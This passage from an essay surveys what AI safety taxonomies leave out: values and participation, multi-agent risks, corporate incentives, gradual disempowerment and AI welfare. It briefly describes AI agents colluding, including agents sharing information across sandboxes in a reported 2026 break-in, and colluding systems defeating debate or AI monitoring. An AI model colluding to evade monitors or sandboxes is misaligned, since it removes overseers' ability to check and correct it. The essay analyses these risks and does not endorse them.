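| Christiano, 2019 | Ruled out of alignment | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Covered | Mentioned | Ruled out, as policy | Mentioned | Absent |
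| Ji and colleagues, 2023 | Covered | Covered | Covered, as governance | Mentioned | Absent |
| Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | Covered | Covered | Covered, as governance | Covered in part, as economic disruption | Absent |
| DeepMind, 2025 | Mentioned | Ruled out, as structural | Ruled out, as structural | Ruled out, as structural | Absent |
| Singapore, 2026 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Mentioned | Absent |

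Some of these judgments were close. "Mentioned" is generous for Christiano's tree, because its branch for coping with AI's impacts is broad enough to cover almost any social problem.

The gaps have narrowed for the first three topics, but much less for gradual harm and not at all for AI welfare. Misuse, which the 2016 list excluded, is no longer a gap. It is one of the two risks that DeepMind's 2025 paper focuses on, and the 2026 Singapore agenda sets priorities for cyberattacks, biological weapons and sexual abuse images. That agenda also calls for adversarial tests of several AI agents working together. Its companion report on agents lists multi-agent stability as one of its ten principles, but says that methods for multi-agent systems are still being researched.

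### Whose values should a system serve?

In a 2023 *Science* article, *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, objected to how people were setting research priorities. They pointed out that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate, and that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers.

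Even if the hospital's ranking system does exactly what the hospital intends, patients may object that nobody asked them how to weigh pain against the risk of death. In its account of a workshop that Lazar helped organize, Stanford Ethics in Society calls community advocacy groups "a notable omission" from much safety work. It also asks how the public could keep challenging the rules that guide a model's training, much as citizens sue over how a government applies its constitution.

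Outsiders may also know things that engineers don't. The Edinburgh Futures Institute gives the example of car safety, where engineers' wrong assumptions about men's and women's bodies led to cars that killed women at much higher rates. The engineers needed better information about the people in the cars. A fairer vote on the engineers' goals would not have prevented the problem, because everyone already wanted safe cars.

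One objection is that the word "safety" becomes less useful as it covers more. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, complains of a "purposeful confusion of terms" between preventing human extinction and making image generators more inclusive. These problems differ in scale and in the skills they require, which is a reason to give them separate headings. But the differences don't show that technical researchers can ignore whose values count.

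Christiano's separation of the two questions is easier to defend, because a hospital could consult every patient and still fail to build a system that does what they decided.

Most of the schemes since 2021 propose research on values, so the remaining gap is mainly in who takes part. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building systems that reason about ethics at an expert level, which gives the public no role. Broader participation can also produce technical work. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes a training method that shows human raters the later consequences of an answer before they judge it. A rater who would otherwise approve of a chatbot's reassuring advice about chest pain might score it lower after seeing that the patient stayed at home.

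### Interactions among many AI systems

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed adding cooperation to a list of research aims that already included safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness. It defined the new field as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" identifies four abilities that cooperation requires: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Suppose a self-driving car needs to cross several busy lanes. Another car has to understand what it is trying to do, and the two have to communicate. The second car may make room only if the first can commit to moving on instead of staying in its lane. Institutions, such as traffic rules or road pricing, can make such arrangements work among thousands of drivers who never meet again.

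*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, starts from three kinds of failure. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when pricing programs keep prices high. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the agents that shared information from separate sandboxes were colluding in this sense.

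Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. They trained one on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The specialized models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The difference is less surprising than it looks, since the researchers trained the models on incompatible rules, but it does show that each model can follow its own rule while the pair blocks an emergency vehicle.

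Hammond and colleagues argue that making individual AI systems safe wouldn't eliminate multi-agent risks, because small errors can compound across a network and several models that are safe individually can together get around safeguards. The usual defense for leaving these risks out is that researchers haven't yet made even one advanced system safe. Hammond and colleagues give this as one reason for the neglect, along with the rarity of multi-agent systems outside controlled settings such as automated warehouses.

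They also expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, but warn that greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse. The case for starting work now is therefore strongest for those two problems. Some researchers have already begun. *Colosseum* (2026), for example, is about auditing AI agents for collusion.

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's report, Hammond and colleagues set alignment aside because it can fail in much the same way with only one AI system. By the test above, this counts as ruling it out with a reason.

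### The organizations that build and deploy AI

Raji and Dobbe used Uber's fatal 2018 crash to argue that safety lists neglect how companies behave. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already described the pressures behind the crash in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They write that the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Raji and Dobbe's statement that the software didn't identify a pedestrian is compatible with this account, since a car can detect an obstacle without recognizing it as a person.

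Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that sorting risks into accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step before the harm. In their example of a self-driving car crash, a list of accident problems would direct researchers to the car's vision or its brake, but the earlier causes were commercial pressure and career incentives, which call for regulation, legal liability or different management. Andrew Critch argues more generally, in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), that no area of technical research is so reliably helpful that a researcher can ignore corporate ethics and geopolitics.

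Hendrycks and colleagues knew about such pressures when they limited their scheme to technical work. They describe how Boeing made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep up with competitors, leading to two crashes that killed 346 people. They also think "high reliability organizations," like those that run nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, may operate future ML systems. Their research directions concern tools such an organization would need, such as a detector with so few false alarms that staff don't learn to ignore it. They don't propose research on how to make an AI company that reliable.

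Their paper also has a good reply to the charge of neglect. Technical research can make safety cheaper, which gives companies less reason to skimp on it, and can provide ready-made solutions for regulators to require. Uber's case partly supports this, since engineers would have had less reason to switch off the brake if it had rarely stopped the car unnecessarily. But the brake the car already had could have prevented the death, and nobody required the company to keep it on.

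The 2026 Singapore agenda comes closer to the critics' view. It says that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

### Harm without a single failure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted analysts to consider harm that would occur even if everyone used AI as intended and it worked as designed. They call this a structural perspective. Their test is whether changing one person's behavior would make much difference to the risk. They compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

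Their historical example is European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables pushed governments toward fast, all-or-nothing mobilization, which some historians think helped turn a crisis into a war. For AI, they imagine systems that can track another country's nuclear missiles. A government that feared losing its missiles might strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system malfunctioned or took part in the fighting.

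*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to society as a whole. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they cannot run without people. Businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labor.

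If AI systems did most of the work, wages would provide less of people's income, so consumers would have less influence over what businesses produce. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would depend less on its citizens, much as some oil-rich states do now. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favor of further automation. Competition would put any company or country that held back at a disadvantage.

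Kulveit and colleagues support some redistribution of wealth by the state but warn that it could shift the problem, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. People could also become richer for a time while losing influence, which would make the danger harder to notice. They think the process could end with people unable to secure even basic necessities, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

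Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that this account underestimates people's power to change the outcome. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse, although history suggests that people also organize, resist and reinterpret new technology. Even a false belief can change events. A bank can fail, for example, because customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise produce opposition long before control was lost.

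This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth, unopposed decline, but Jedlička somewhat overstates it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes and cultural resistance, although they expect competition to weaken them. Despite his objection, Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict, which would be another structural risk for researchers to study.

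Some classifications now include gradual harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a category for gradual loss of control, which it describes as unintentional and involving many agents. In its example, AI displaces workers until people can't afford to live. It concludes that much of the response would have to come downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

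Kulveit and colleagues suggest some research that could start sooner. Economists could track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and political scientists could measure whether voting still changes what governments do. Researchers still need a way to tell AI that helps people do their work from AI that displaces their influence. These projects need expertise that most ML laboratories lack, which may be one reason technical agendas include few research directions on the topic.

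### The welfare of AI systems

All eight schemes leave out AI welfare because AI safety usually means preventing harm from AI systems, while AI welfare concerns harm to them. An AI system has welfare if it has interests of its own that matter morally, so that events can be good or bad for it.

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argue that there is a realistic possibility of such systems by about 2035. One of their two arguments concerns consciousness, and the other "robust agency," which involves certain kinds of planning and reasoning. The consciousness argument has three steps:

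1. Being conscious is enough to make a system matter morally.
2. Certain computational features are enough to make a system conscious.
3. Some AI systems will have those features soon.

Suppose someone gives the first step a 90% chance of being true, the second a 20% chance if the first is true, and the third a 50% chance if the first two are. The chance that all three are true is then 9%. These illustrative numbers show how a person could doubt that AI will be conscious and still think companies should prepare. Long and colleagues recommend that companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and develop policies for treating them appropriately.

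The main difficulty is that mistakes in either direction could do serious harm. People might mistreat a vast number of beings that matter, as Long and colleagues think they do on factory farms, or they might sacrifice human interests to protect machines that feel nothing. It's therefore unclear what erring on the side of caution would mean. The neuroscientist Anil Seth believes conscious AI is far away and might be impossible, but he too says it would be unwise to dismiss the possibility.

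Safety authors can reasonably leave the science of consciousness to others, but they have less reason to ignore how welfare might affect their methods, such as retraining a system, testing it under hostile conditions or shutting it down. Long and colleagues leave the relation between welfare and safety to later work.

### Which omissions affect alignment?

The question of whose values to serve affects alignment most directly, because any definition of alignment has to specify whose intentions count.

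Interactions among AI systems affect the methods of alignment more than its definition. Debate and AI monitoring both use one AI system to expose another's faults, and either could fail if the two colluded. Hammond and colleagues warn that systems with similar training might be able to collude. They also point out that other learning agents change the conditions a system faces, so a system that behaved well when tested alone might behave badly among them. Researchers who work only on alignment therefore still have reason to study groups of agents.

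Organizational failures affect whether anyone uses good alignment methods. A company under pressure may release a system before its researchers have finished checking it, whatever definition of alignment they use.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could gradually drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions. Better alignment of individual systems might speed this up, because employers would be more willing to replace people with systems they trusted. They propose research on "ecosystem alignment," meaning how to preserve human values and influence in a society of interacting people and machines. This uses "alignment" much more broadly than any of the eight schemes does.

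AI welfare could limit what researchers may do to make a system match human intentions, but it wouldn't change what matching them means. Animal welfare rules similarly limit experiments without changing what they are meant to find out.

### How much should one agenda cover?

A technical agenda has to be narrow enough for researchers to act on, and even people who want to add topics agree it needs limits. Dafoe and colleagues recommended a precise scope for cooperative AI because they feared it would otherwise become an "amorphous cloud of meaning."

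*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) takes the opposite view and argues for judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without arbitrary distinctions. Narrow definitions may also help keep safety and ethics researchers apart, although their different training and conferences would partly separate them anyway.

The evidence that topics lose people and money when taxonomies omit them is mostly indirect. Lazar and Nelson describe companies funding safety research while cutting other teams, but this doesn't show that a taxonomy caused the cuts. Cooperative AI is a partial counterexample. It had no heading in the 2016 list or the 2021 scheme, yet it now has its own foundation, and more than 40 researchers contributed to the foundation's 2025 report. It may be harder for a topic without such backing to grow outside the main lists.

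A narrow agenda does the least harm when it lists what it leaves out and who might work on it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) did this for privacy, fairness and policy. The greater danger is that many agendas will leave out the same topic, each for a sensible reason. ML researchers can leave companies' incentives to regulators, and a single developer can leave them to governments, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe found that regulators often lacked the resources and expertise to deal with them.
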